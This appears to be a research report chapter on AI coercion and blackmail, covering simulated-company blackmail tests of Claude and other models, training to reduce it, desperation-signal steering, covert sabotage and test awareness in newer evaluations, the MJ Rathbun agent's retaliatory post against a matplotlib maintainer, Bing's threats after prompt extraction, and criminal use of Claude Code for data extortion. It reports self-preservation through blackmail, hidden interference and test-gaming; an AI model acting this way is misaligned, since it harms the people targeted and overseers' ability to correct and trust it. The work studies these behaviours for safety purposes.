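The Zero Energy test ended when a model gained control, so it did not measure how long the model could have kept it. AISI noted in an earlier report that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms. Irregular's results suggest that models have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. On individual challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100 per cent of the time, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, it scored 52 per cent, up from 51 per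 cent.

An AI might not need to stay hidden if it could easily break in again. It could retake a network soon after the operator restored it or, if it had many possible targets, move on to another. But each break-in would give defenders a chance to find and fix the flaw, and they could use AI models to help.

Unlike a government that threatens to bomb a bridge, which can still bomb it a week later, a hacker who gives advance warning may lose the ability to attack. A hospital that learns of an intruder can disconnect its computers the same day. Hackers therefore have a reason to do the damage first and then demand payment for undoing it, for example by encrypting files and selling the key. A disease is harder to use this way, because nobody can recall it once it is spreading. The most an AI could offer is a treatment or a vaccine, as U3 does.

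### Two ransomware attacks

Criminals have already disrupted fuel supplies and hospitals with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays for the key.

In May 2021, the group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The attack locked some of the company's business computers, and Colonial shut down the pipeline because it didn't know how far the intruders had got. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry. The company paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, within about a day. The unlocking tool it received was so slow that staff relied mainly on their own backups, and the pipeline restarted five days after the shutdown.

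The hackers therefore disrupted fuel supplies without ever controlling the pipeline. An AI could exploit the same caution, since a power company might shut down equipment if it only suspected that an intruder had reached it. But the disruption drew the US government's attention. DarkSide said it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. About a week after the attack, it told its partners that it had lost access to its servers and was closing. In June the Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin, worth about $2.3 million by then.

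In June 2024, a group called Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. Qilin reportedly demanded $50 million. Synnovis did not pay, and Qilin published stolen patient data later that month. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. They also used up scarce type O blood, which is safer to give when staff can't quickly match a patient's blood type. Synnovis took months to rebuild its systems. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to one patient's death.

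Colonial paid a sum that was small compared with the cost of staying shut, while Synnovis refused a much larger demand even though patients were at risk. Two cases are too few to show how often victims pay, and the companies also differed in what they could restore for themselves. But both groups of attackers wanted money, which almost any company can provide. A blood-testing firm couldn't give an AI a power station or protect its data centre from an air strike. For either, the AI would need the government to care enough about the patients to give in, and the government could use the weeks of disruption to help the hospitals recover and look for the AI's servers.

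## Blackmail by AI models in simulated companies

Human criminals carried out the attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Synnovis. The best-known evidence that AI models will threaten people without instructions to do so comes from tests in which a model reads a fictional company's email and learns that the company is about to replace it.

### The Claude Opus 4 test

Anthropic described one such test in May 2025, in the system card (a developer's report on how it tested a new model) for Claude Opus 4. The researchers told Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon take it offline and install a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the switch was having an affair.

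Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead, and did so more often when the emails suggested that the new system had different values. But even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Opus 4's values, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. Concern for its values can't easily explain that figure, since such a system would presumably serve them better. Earlier Claude models also blackmailed the engineer, though less often.

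Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by legitimate means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The researchers recorded the 84 per cent blackmail rate in a scenario they had designed to elicit blackmail, where the model's only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement.

The threats were easy to spot. In dozens of hours of reading transcripts, Anthropic's staff saw only explicit attempts at self-preservation. When they told Opus 4 to do something harmful quietly while it did a harmless task, it could usually do both, but it always gave itself away. Anthropic also found the extreme behaviour hard to produce and saw no sign that it affected ordinary work. Opus 4 is thus very unlike Alex, the model in Cotra's story, which behaves well until it expects to win.

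### Why the model made threats

Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for AI agents that knowingly act against the people they work for in pursuit of a goal. A year after the system card, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for this behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Claude might have picked it up from other training, such as practice at difficult tasks. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from its initial training on huge amounts of text.

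Kutasov and colleagues think gaps in Claude 4's safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. Almost all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, which taught the model little about how to behave with an email account and a job to do. They suggest that the model treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way it predicted an AI character would act. It had probably learned how such characters behave from science fiction, where AIs often turn on people. Archer and Suhendra similarly describe language models as "plot extenders".

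In at least one version of the blackmail scenario, the AI is named Alex. The AI's name affected behavior in a different test, which gave the model a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when that scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The safety training had apparently improved the character called Claude more than the other characters the model could play.

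Kutasov and colleagues also trained several versions of a smaller Claude model further by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. If this kind of training had caused the problem, more of it should have made the models worse, but they improved. However, the tasks were meant to teach harmlessness, so the result is stronger evidence against the first explanation than against the second, in which training for other purposes caused the problem.

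### Training the behaviour away

Anthropic first tried training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI had not taken the unethical option, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. In three tests where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent.

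The researchers then had the AI generate new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about what it was doing and to leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The AI declined to misbehave in both sets of examples, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss why misbehaving would be wrong. Training on the best of the new sets reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. Training on nearly three times as much of this material, about 85 million tokens (words or parts of words), reduced it to about 1 per cent.

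A dataset of only 3 million tokens did just as well, even though it looked nothing like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or getting round oversight, and asked the AI for advice. The AI had no tools, and nobody was threatening to replace it. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

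In one sample answer, a model that chose blackmail called it "an ethical gray area" but argued that its main task was to serve American interests, which it couldn't do once it was gone. In another, written after the advice training, a model in the same scenario listed five options. It rejected blackmail, and also rejected telling managers about the affair, because the affair had nothing to do with the decision. It concluded that an AI willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down should be shut down.

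Training a model on imitations of the blackmail test was a poor way to make it safer in general. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. A model can learn to refuse when an email reveals an affair and a shutdown without learning why coercion is wrong. This training also makes the test an unreliable warning, because the developer can no longer tell from a low score how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations.

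Kutasov and colleagues got a more general improvement by changing what the model expected of AIs. They took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on fictional stories in which AIs behave well and on documents about the constitution. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism in ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Training on a large set of these stories and documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

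Anthropic has used these methods on every model since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests. The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that the methods may work less well on more capable ones. They also do not think a score of zero rules out harmful behaviour in situations the tests don't cover.

### A signal of desperation

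Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes what happens inside a model as it decides to blackmail someone. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. They could then look for the "desperate" pattern in other situations and strengthen or weaken it, a technique known as steering.

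Researchers tested an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 that blackmailed in 22 per cent of runs across a set of scenarios. In one scenario, the model played Alex, an email assistant, and learned that the chief technology officer was about to replace Alex and was having an affair. A pattern of activity inside the model associated with desperation first appeared while it read emails in which the officer begged a colleague to keep quiet, so the pattern could reflect another character's situation as well as Alex's. The pattern appeared again as the model wrote its response, and rose sharply as the model noted that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. It fell back to its normal level when the model resumed routine email.

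Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less so. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model wrote things like "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Weakening "nervous" also led to more blackmail, as if the model had lost its hesitation.

A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the entire company about the affair, which left it with nothing to bargain with. A victim who expected to be exposed either way would have no reason to comply.

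*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the "desperation" pattern may track the model's situation instead of anything like an emotion. People use emotional language to describe situations, so a model's internal record of having few options left would probably look like "desperation" to researchers who used emotional stories to search for it. Peiris bases this mainly on tests in which models cheated on impossible tasks, not on the blackmail runs. In those tests, the pattern faded as soon as a model found a way to cheat, and strengthening it could make a model cheat more while its writing stayed calm.

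The difference matters for detecting blackmail by monitoring for desperation. If the pattern only shows that a model has run out of options, a monitor might catch an AI in that position but miss one that routinely uses threats without desperation. Peiris proposes looking for emotion patterns in episodes where a model hid what it was doing. If those patterns stayed flat while other signals of concealment were strong, emotion-based monitoring would be missing important cases of concealment.

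*World Properties without World Models* (2026) sorted stories into twelve emotions without a language model. It used a much older technique, averaging fixed sets of numbers that represent the words in each story. The method was right 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing. Finding an emotion pattern in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model has a concept of that emotion. The steering results are harder to dismiss, because changing the pattern changed how often the model made threats.

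### Trust and distrust in the prompt

A few sentences about the company can also change how often a model coerces people. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) takes the term in its title from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, which explains that the computer HAL tried to kill its crew because it had contradictory orders. Hryszko thinks training puts language models in a similar position by rewarding them both for pleasing users and for suspecting them. On this theory, models flatter users in normal conditions and switch to coercion when something threatens their existence.

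In Hryszko's version of the test, the model again plays Alex, an email assistant whose goal is to promote the long-term interests of the United States. Alex reads that the chief executive is having an affair, that the company plans to replace Alex, and that one employee feels uneasy about the plan. Hryszko ended the instructions in three ways. The neutral version gave dull facts such as the company's founding date. The trusting version said that Alex had worked with the team for 18 months, that colleagues valued its judgement and that nobody was testing it. The distrustful version said that colleagues had doubts about AI and that Alex's role depended on its next review.

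Hryszko ran each version 200 times on four models. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the results, and a run counted as coercive only if it passed two separate checks. Coercion included blackmail and other actions such as sabotage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acted coercively in 41.5 per cent of neutral runs, 19.0 per cent of trusting runs and 37.5 per cent of distrustful ones. Rates for Grok-4 ranged from 4.5 to 7.5 per cent and for Claude Opus 4 from 1.5 to 3.0 per cent, while GPT-4o never acted coercively.

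Another 600 runs on Gemini, which brought the total to 3,000, showed that the trusting version worked mainly when the model could write private notes before it acted. It reduced coercion from 42 per cent to 20 per cent with notes, but only from 42 per cent to 35 per cent without them, and the smaller drop could have been due to chance.

These results are better evidence that wording matters than that Hryszko's theory is right. The theory predicted that distrust would increase coercion, but Gemini's rate was slightly lower in the distrustful version than in the neutral one, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The trusting version also combined friendliness with the claim that nobody was testing the model, and either could explain its effect. The other three models coerced too rarely to show whether the trusting version worked on them.

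Opus 4 blackmailed in 84 per cent of Anthropic's runs but coerced anyone in at most 3 per cent of Hryszko's. Hryszko used a simpler version that asked for a single response, and Anthropic may have changed the model's behaviour since the first test. Anthropic had also deliberately removed the model's other ways of surviving. A figure like 84 per cent therefore describes one model in one scenario, and is weak evidence of how the same model would behave if the emails in its inbox were slightly different.

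A model can consider its leverage even if it rarely resorts to blackmail. Strategic reasoning appeared in 80 per cent of Opus 4's private notes in the neutral version and 40 per cent in the trusting version. In the neutral version, some notes discussed what might happen if the affair came out. Hryszko argues that a model that avoids coercion only because it expects coercion to fail might threaten somebody when it expects to succeed. A capable AI that preferred pay and persuasion for practical reasons would pose the same danger.

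### Models from other companies

Newer tests on models from other companies show that some blackmail often and others never do. *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that anyone can download, running four versions of the blackmail scenario 25 times each. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B blackmailed in 64 to 76 per cent of runs, depending on the version, and the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B did so in 0 to 8 per cent. Two Llama 3.1 models from Meta and two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI never did.

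One of the four versions gave the model no particular goal to protect, and the larger Qwen model still blackmailed in 64 per cent of runs. Opus 4 also made threats when its successor would have the same values. Both results suggest that the prospect of replacement can be enough to prompt blackmail.

A model that never blackmailed could still do harm when asked. In two versions of a related scenario, the larger Llama model leaked confidential documents in 80 per cent of runs when an outsider asked for them. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports something similar for the newer Llama 3.3 70B, which blackmailed in under 3 per cent of runs even after extra training that made it much more likely to leak. A model that does what outsiders ask may be more useful to a criminal than one that makes threats on its own initiative.

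Some recent models may have learned to pass this test. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, tried the scenario on GPT-5.4 nano, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and saw no blackmail in 24 runs. Several responses were cut off by a length limit, but the models had already rejected blackmail by that point. Cooper and Velásquez suspect that developers now train their models to refuse blackmail in this scenario because it has been public for so long, and they call for harder, less public scenarios.

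Twenty-four runs is a small sample, though, since models that blackmailed 12 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing no blackmail. The results for Qwen 3.5, released in 2026, also show that not every developer has trained this behaviour away, even in a scenario that has been public since 2025.

### Hidden acts in newer tests

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes Anthropic's progress in reducing blackmail and describes four other failures in simulated workplaces. Models secretly changed code, helped a user commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

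In the first of these scenarios, the model worked at an AI laboratory and objected to an experiment there. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, secretly interfered once. The other ten models never hid their interference in 200 runs, but many interfered and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in two.

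Twenty runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but too few to rank the models. A count of 11 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 34 to 74 per cent. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario while testing it on certain models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, so a low count for another model may only mean that nobody looked for a version that would produce the behaviour in that model.

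The Gemini runs fit the view that a capable AI would prefer concealment to threats. But they don't show that models have moved from threats to concealment, because Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of failure and reported the most interesting ones.

### Whether the models knew it was a test

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual to pass, or it might play along and write the blackmail that seems to fit the plot. Summerfield and colleagues raised a related worry when they compared the scripts of such tests to trainers who unknowingly cue an ape.

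In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs (58 per cent) and in 4 of the other 8 (50 per cent). The rates are similar, but with so few runs a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore treats the rate at which models voice suspicion as a minimum for how often they suspect a test. The researchers trained a model to keep such suspicions out of its written reasoning but to put a special mark in its answer when it had them. The mark lets them check whether methods for reading a model's internal activity detect unstated suspicions.

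Kutasov and colleagues ruled out the possibility that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 had learned about the scenario from their initial training text, because that training ended before Anthropic published its research on blackmail. The models could still have noticed that the scenario was artificial, since a real inbox would rarely contain both evidence of an employee's affair and a plan to replace the AI assistant that reads it.

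### From a written threat to a result

The number of threats that AI agents will make in real offices depends on how many agents there are, how often each meets a situation like the test, and how often it then makes a threat. The tests estimate only the last of these. Suppose there are a million agents, and each year one in 10,000 faces replacement and has access to a damaging secret about someone who could stop it. Those 100 situations would lead to 84 threats a year at Opus 4's rate in Anthropic's test, but only two at its neutral rate in Hryszko's. Nobody knows how often such situations really occur. A real agent would often have other options too, such as pleading with managers, which Opus 4 preferred.

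Unlike Hackenburg's persuasion experiments, the blackmail tests also don't measure whether the attempt works. They count a run once the model makes the threat, and no real person has to decide whether to yield. The results therefore show that some models can find leverage, choose a target and write a message without help, but not what share of engineers would have given in.

There are reasons to think the threats would have achieved little. In one version of the scenario, the chief executive and the chief technology officer had already approved the AI's replacement, and the security team knew about it. Kyle, the executive being blackmailed, would have had to explain to all of them why he was cancelling the replacement. That makes his *c*, the cost of complying, much higher than it would be for a technician who only has to leave a server on. He would also have known exactly which AI was threatening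 him and had the authority to delete it within minutes.

Fear for his marriage might still have persuaded Kyle to invent a technical problem and postpone the job. The tests don't measure whether a model could use the delay, for example by finding leverage over Kyle's superiors.

The threat could also fail if its target read it too late. The model in Anthropic's desperation study had seven minutes left when it chose blackmail, so an officer who had gone to lunch would not have read the message in time.

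## Pressure on people by AI systems in real use

AI systems have also threatened real people. In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users access to a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got the chatbot to reveal its internal rules and posted them on Twitter. According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023), he later asked what it knew about him, and it correctly listed some personal details and called him a potential threat. NDTV (2023) reported that when he accused the chatbot of bluffing, it replied that it could expose his personal information and ruin his chances of getting a job or a degree. The chatbot also told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, then deleted the messages.

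Bing could search the web and write replies, but it had no means to carry out these threats. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, mentions sending email only as a feature users had requested. Von Hagen told Time he felt in no danger for now, so in Ellsberg's terms his *q* was close to zero. Microsoft thought chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company soon limited conversations to six turns.

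### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself "MJ Rathbun" offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, which people download about 130 million times a month. The agent had its own accounts and blog, and it ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, turned the change down. He described what happened next in a series of posts that began with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

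Shambaugh had two reasons for closing the request. Matplotlib required a person who understood the change to take responsibility for any new code, because maintainers were struggling to review many poor AI-written contributions. The maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than making the change himself would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it.

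The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented some invented details as fact. Mossdorf, in *WTF*, quotes the agent's complaint that its own 36 per cent speed-up was unwelcome while Shambaugh's 25 per cent was fine. The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed request, adding "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

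In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including that research could be a weapon and that blog posts create permanent records of bad behaviour. The next day, after public criticism, it wrote that it had crossed a line. It apologised and promised to focus on the work and not on the people, but the original attack stayed online.

With help from a reader, Shambaugh later reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub, the website where matplotlib's developers share and review code. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack 8 hours in.

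### What the operator said

The person running the agent came forward anonymously about a week after the attack and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders, and blog often about its activities, which saved the operator from having to read messages from the agent. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

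According to the statement, which Shambaugh reprinted on The Shamblog, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went online. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to act more professionally. The agent kept running until six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology to Shambaugh that applied only "if" the experiment had harmed him.

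The operator had also switched between several models from different companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. As a result, no outsider knows which model wrote the attack, so the case can't be compared with any model's score in the blackmail tests. Nor can any developer use it to find a fault in its own training.

The operator did publish SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back against anyone who tried to intimidate it, and champion free speech, but also not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and nothing about attacking anyone.

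OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared or changed. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others read like AI writing. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some of the file and the agent added to it.

### Coercion, retaliation or shaming

Shambaugh described the attack as an AI's attempt to bully its way into people's software, and Willison called it an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into approving the code. It had some parts of a threat, including a fairly clear demand, since writing "judge the code" under a closed request amounts to asking the maintainers to reopen it. The leverage was Shambaugh's reputation, and the harm to it was real enough that he worried about how a future employer's chatbot would interpret the post.

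But the agent never made the harm conditional. It published the attack first and didn't offer to take it down if Shambaugh accepted the code. The post would be online whatever he did, so avoiding it could not be a reason to give in. In the formula *q* − *r* > *c*/*h*, both *q* and *r* were 1 for that post, so the left side was zero and complying was not worthwhile for any *c* above zero. On Nozick's definition, the post was not an attempt at coercion, because the agent did not say in it what it would do if Shambaugh kept the request closed.

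Schelling described threateners who teach a lesson by carrying out a small part of the harm, and the maintainer could still reasonably have feared more posts if he read the agent's advice to "fight back". Other maintainers might also have taken the attack as a warning about what happens to people who reject an agent's code. But neither the post nor the comment mentioned further attacks, and the agent apologised a day later.

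"Retaliation" describes the attack better, though it was also an attempt to shame Shambaugh into changing his mind. The agent appealed to his conscience by telling him he was better than this, and it told everyone else he was a hypocrite, which might have led them to put pressure on him. Pressure from other people can work without any threat from the agent. A maintainer who received hundreds of hostile comments might accept a harmless change just to make them stop, even though the agent could not call off the commenters.

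An agent like this would also have had trouble making a believable promise. According to its personality file, it woke up fresh each session and its files were its memory. The agent or its operator could rewrite those files, and the operator could change the underlying model. Shambaugh told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that an agent with a different core personality would be a completely different entity. If so, the apology did not guarantee how the agent would behave later, although Shambaugh reported no further attacks.

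### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

Good evidence suggests that a human did not write the posts. The agent researched Shambaugh and produced successive posts of around 1,000 words faster than a person could have by hand. The posts had the headings, dashes and made-up facts typical of AI writing, whereas the operator's statement rambled and contained spelling mistakes. The operator's apostrophes were also curly, as if pasted from a word processor, while the agent's were straight.

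However, little of this evidence shows that nobody ordered the attack. An operator could have told the agent in one sentence to retaliate and then left it alone, and the record on GitHub would look the same. The 59 hours of activity show that no person was steering the agent the whole time, but Shambaugh told Weiss that writing the attack took only an hour or two of that. A log of the operator's messages could show whether the operator ordered it, but the operator has not published one.

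Schneier's *Malicious AI* (February 2026) drew attention to the case, and a reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected to the word "autonomous". Feenberg argued that nobody who hadn't seen the agent's prompt could know whether it had acted alone, and that an AI can no more take responsibility for what it writes than a typewriter can. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but noted that prompting one to do it would be trivial. The AI Incident Database lists the attack as alleged (*Incident 1373*).

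The operator also had reasons to mislead people. An anonymous author loses nothing by making a false statement, and admitting to ordering the attack would have been more embarrassing than admitting to neglect. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, and its price rose and then crashed. This suggests a financial motive for a hoax, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists were responsible. He also cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

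Other details fit the operator's account better. A troll would probably have attacked more than one person, would have had little reason to make the agent apologise, and could not have predicted that a quarrel over a minor code change would become world news. The personality file in the operator's statement also matched one that the agent had posted, apart from a few missing lines at the end. But this is weak support, because the operator could upload posts to the agent's blog and might have written both. The agent's own account is even weaker evidence. In one comment it wrote that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the attack, but it also seemed to say that it had deployed itself.

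Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference to the public whether a person or the agent itself was behind the attack. Either somebody now has a cheap and nearly untraceable tool for harassment, or an agent attacked a person who stood in its way. A reader of Shambaugh's blog disagreed, arguing that uncertainty about who did it lets people pass off deliberate abuse as an innocent error. Shambaugh had also claimed that ordinary chatbots refuse to write attacks on people, but the same reader doubted that this meant much. The reader said an operator would have asked for an emotional response to discrimination, not a smear.

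The answer matters for judging whether AI systems make threats on their own. If the operator gave the order, this was a person using AI to harass someone. If not, it is a rare example, outside researchers' experiments, of a model choosing to harm someone who had blocked its task. Even then, the operator had given it a combative personality and told it not to ask before replying to people. One case can't show how often agents behave like this. OpenClaw was already on hundreds of thousands of computers, and a victim with less time or a smaller audience might never have told anyone.

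### What the attack achieved

Matplotlib did not accept the code. After more discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed-up depended too much on the particular machine and was not worth having, so they would have rejected it from a human too. Shambaugh also could not have given in quietly, as the technician could by leaving a server on, because any approval would have been public. His colleagues would have seen him break the project's rule and could have reversed the change.

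He replied to the agent politely. He explained the policy, called the post a wholly inappropriate response, and said that such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban. He held whoever had deployed the agent responsible for its conduct. He wrote the reply mostly for other AI agents that might read the page. The same day, he spent hours drafting his own account, hoping it would overtake the agent's.

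The attack persuaded some onlookers. Shambaugh estimated on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. This is a rough estimate from a limited sample, but it suggests that the agent could win support from people who saw only its version, even though it failed to get its code accepted.

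Ars Technica then covered the incident in an article containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool used by its reporter had made up. The site retracted the article and apologised. Shambaugh pointed out that he could complain to an editor about the article but had nobody to hold responsible for the agent's post. He told Weiss that finding the operator would take one subpoena to GitHub, another to the email provider, and perhaps more after that. The agent stopped only after the operator had come forward and Shambaugh had asked for it to be shut down.

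Maintainers are likely to face more pressure of this kind, because anyone who gets code into a popular library can reach the computers of everyone who installs it. MJ Rathbun offered only a speed improvement, but an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test pressed a maintainer to approve malicious code.

Shambaugh considers himself lucky, and wrote on The Shamblog that "the next thousand people won't be ready." The agent's website identified it as an AI, so he knew that an angry stranger probably wouldn't turn up at his house. He already used AI coding tools and had been following OpenClaw. He had been careful about what he posted under his real name, removed his details from companies that sell personal data, and frozen his credit. He also had the skill and free time to answer at length.

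The agent also had very little material to use against Shambaugh. It attacked him over his public coding record, and he told Weiss that he didn't consider the result libellous. Shambaugh asked what would have happened if the agent had found something he needed to hide, or had sent his family a false accusation with a generated picture. An agent that knew a real secret about him could have written to him privately and demanded that he approve the code. He could not then have responded publicly without drawing attention to the secret.

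## AI in data extortion and sextortion

Criminals already use AI to look for secrets in stolen files. Most of the known cases are data extortion, in which thieves copy an organisation's data and demand money not to publish it. The thieves have to find a victim, steal and sort the data, work out which disclosure would hurt most, set a price, write the threat and negotiate. This used to require several skilled people. In several cases reported since August 2025, AI did much of the work, though there is less evidence that it negotiates.

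### One criminal, seventeen organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data Claude had copied, rather than locking the victims' files. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, and a few were higher.

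Claude searched thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped the criminal break in, and disguised the malware so that security products wouldn't recognise it. It then extracted and organised personal, medical and financial records. It read the victims' accounts to judge how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes that quoted their finances and staff numbers and named the regulations they might have broken.

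Anthropic published mock-ups of these documents. One is a "profit plan" targeting an organisation with donors. It lists the budget, salaries and donor records that Claude had found, and several ways to make money from them. The criminal could threaten the organisation, sell the data, threaten major donors one by one, or threaten the organisation first and fall back on the other options. The plan includes an estimate of how likely the threat against the organisation is to succeed.

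Another mock-up is a ransom note to a company with defence contracts. It names the regulators, competitors and newspapers that would receive the files, and presents the demand (Ellsberg's *c*) as a small fraction of what the company would otherwise lose (*h*). It also promises to destroy the data after payment, an assurance that most threats leave unspoken.

The criminal decided to extort money and gave Claude a file of standing instructions, which set out preferred methods and how to rank targets, and falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Within those limits, Claude made many of the decisions, including which data to take and how to word the demands, but it was doing what the criminal wanted rather than scheming against its user. The false description might explain why Claude helped with the break-ins, but it can't explain the profit plan, because a security tester has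 no reason to threaten donors.

Anthropic's account of the case ends with the ransom notes and their contact addresses. It doesn't describe Claude bargaining with a victim or report how many victims paid, so the case shows that one person with an AI agent could threaten 17 organisations, but not that the threats worked.

In the same month, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built to test whether a language model could run an attack from start to finish, including writing a ransom note tailored to the files it found. The prototype is evidence of what a model can do in a laboratory, but it had no real victims, unlike the Claude Code case, which involved hospitals and emergency services.

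### Bigger thefts in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Several involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it unless the owners pay. One operator automatically searched 1.8 million Android apps for access keys that developers had left in them. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. Another affiliate broke into a software company and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

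A thief looking for data may also find other kinds of leverage. At an energy company, the affiliates claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

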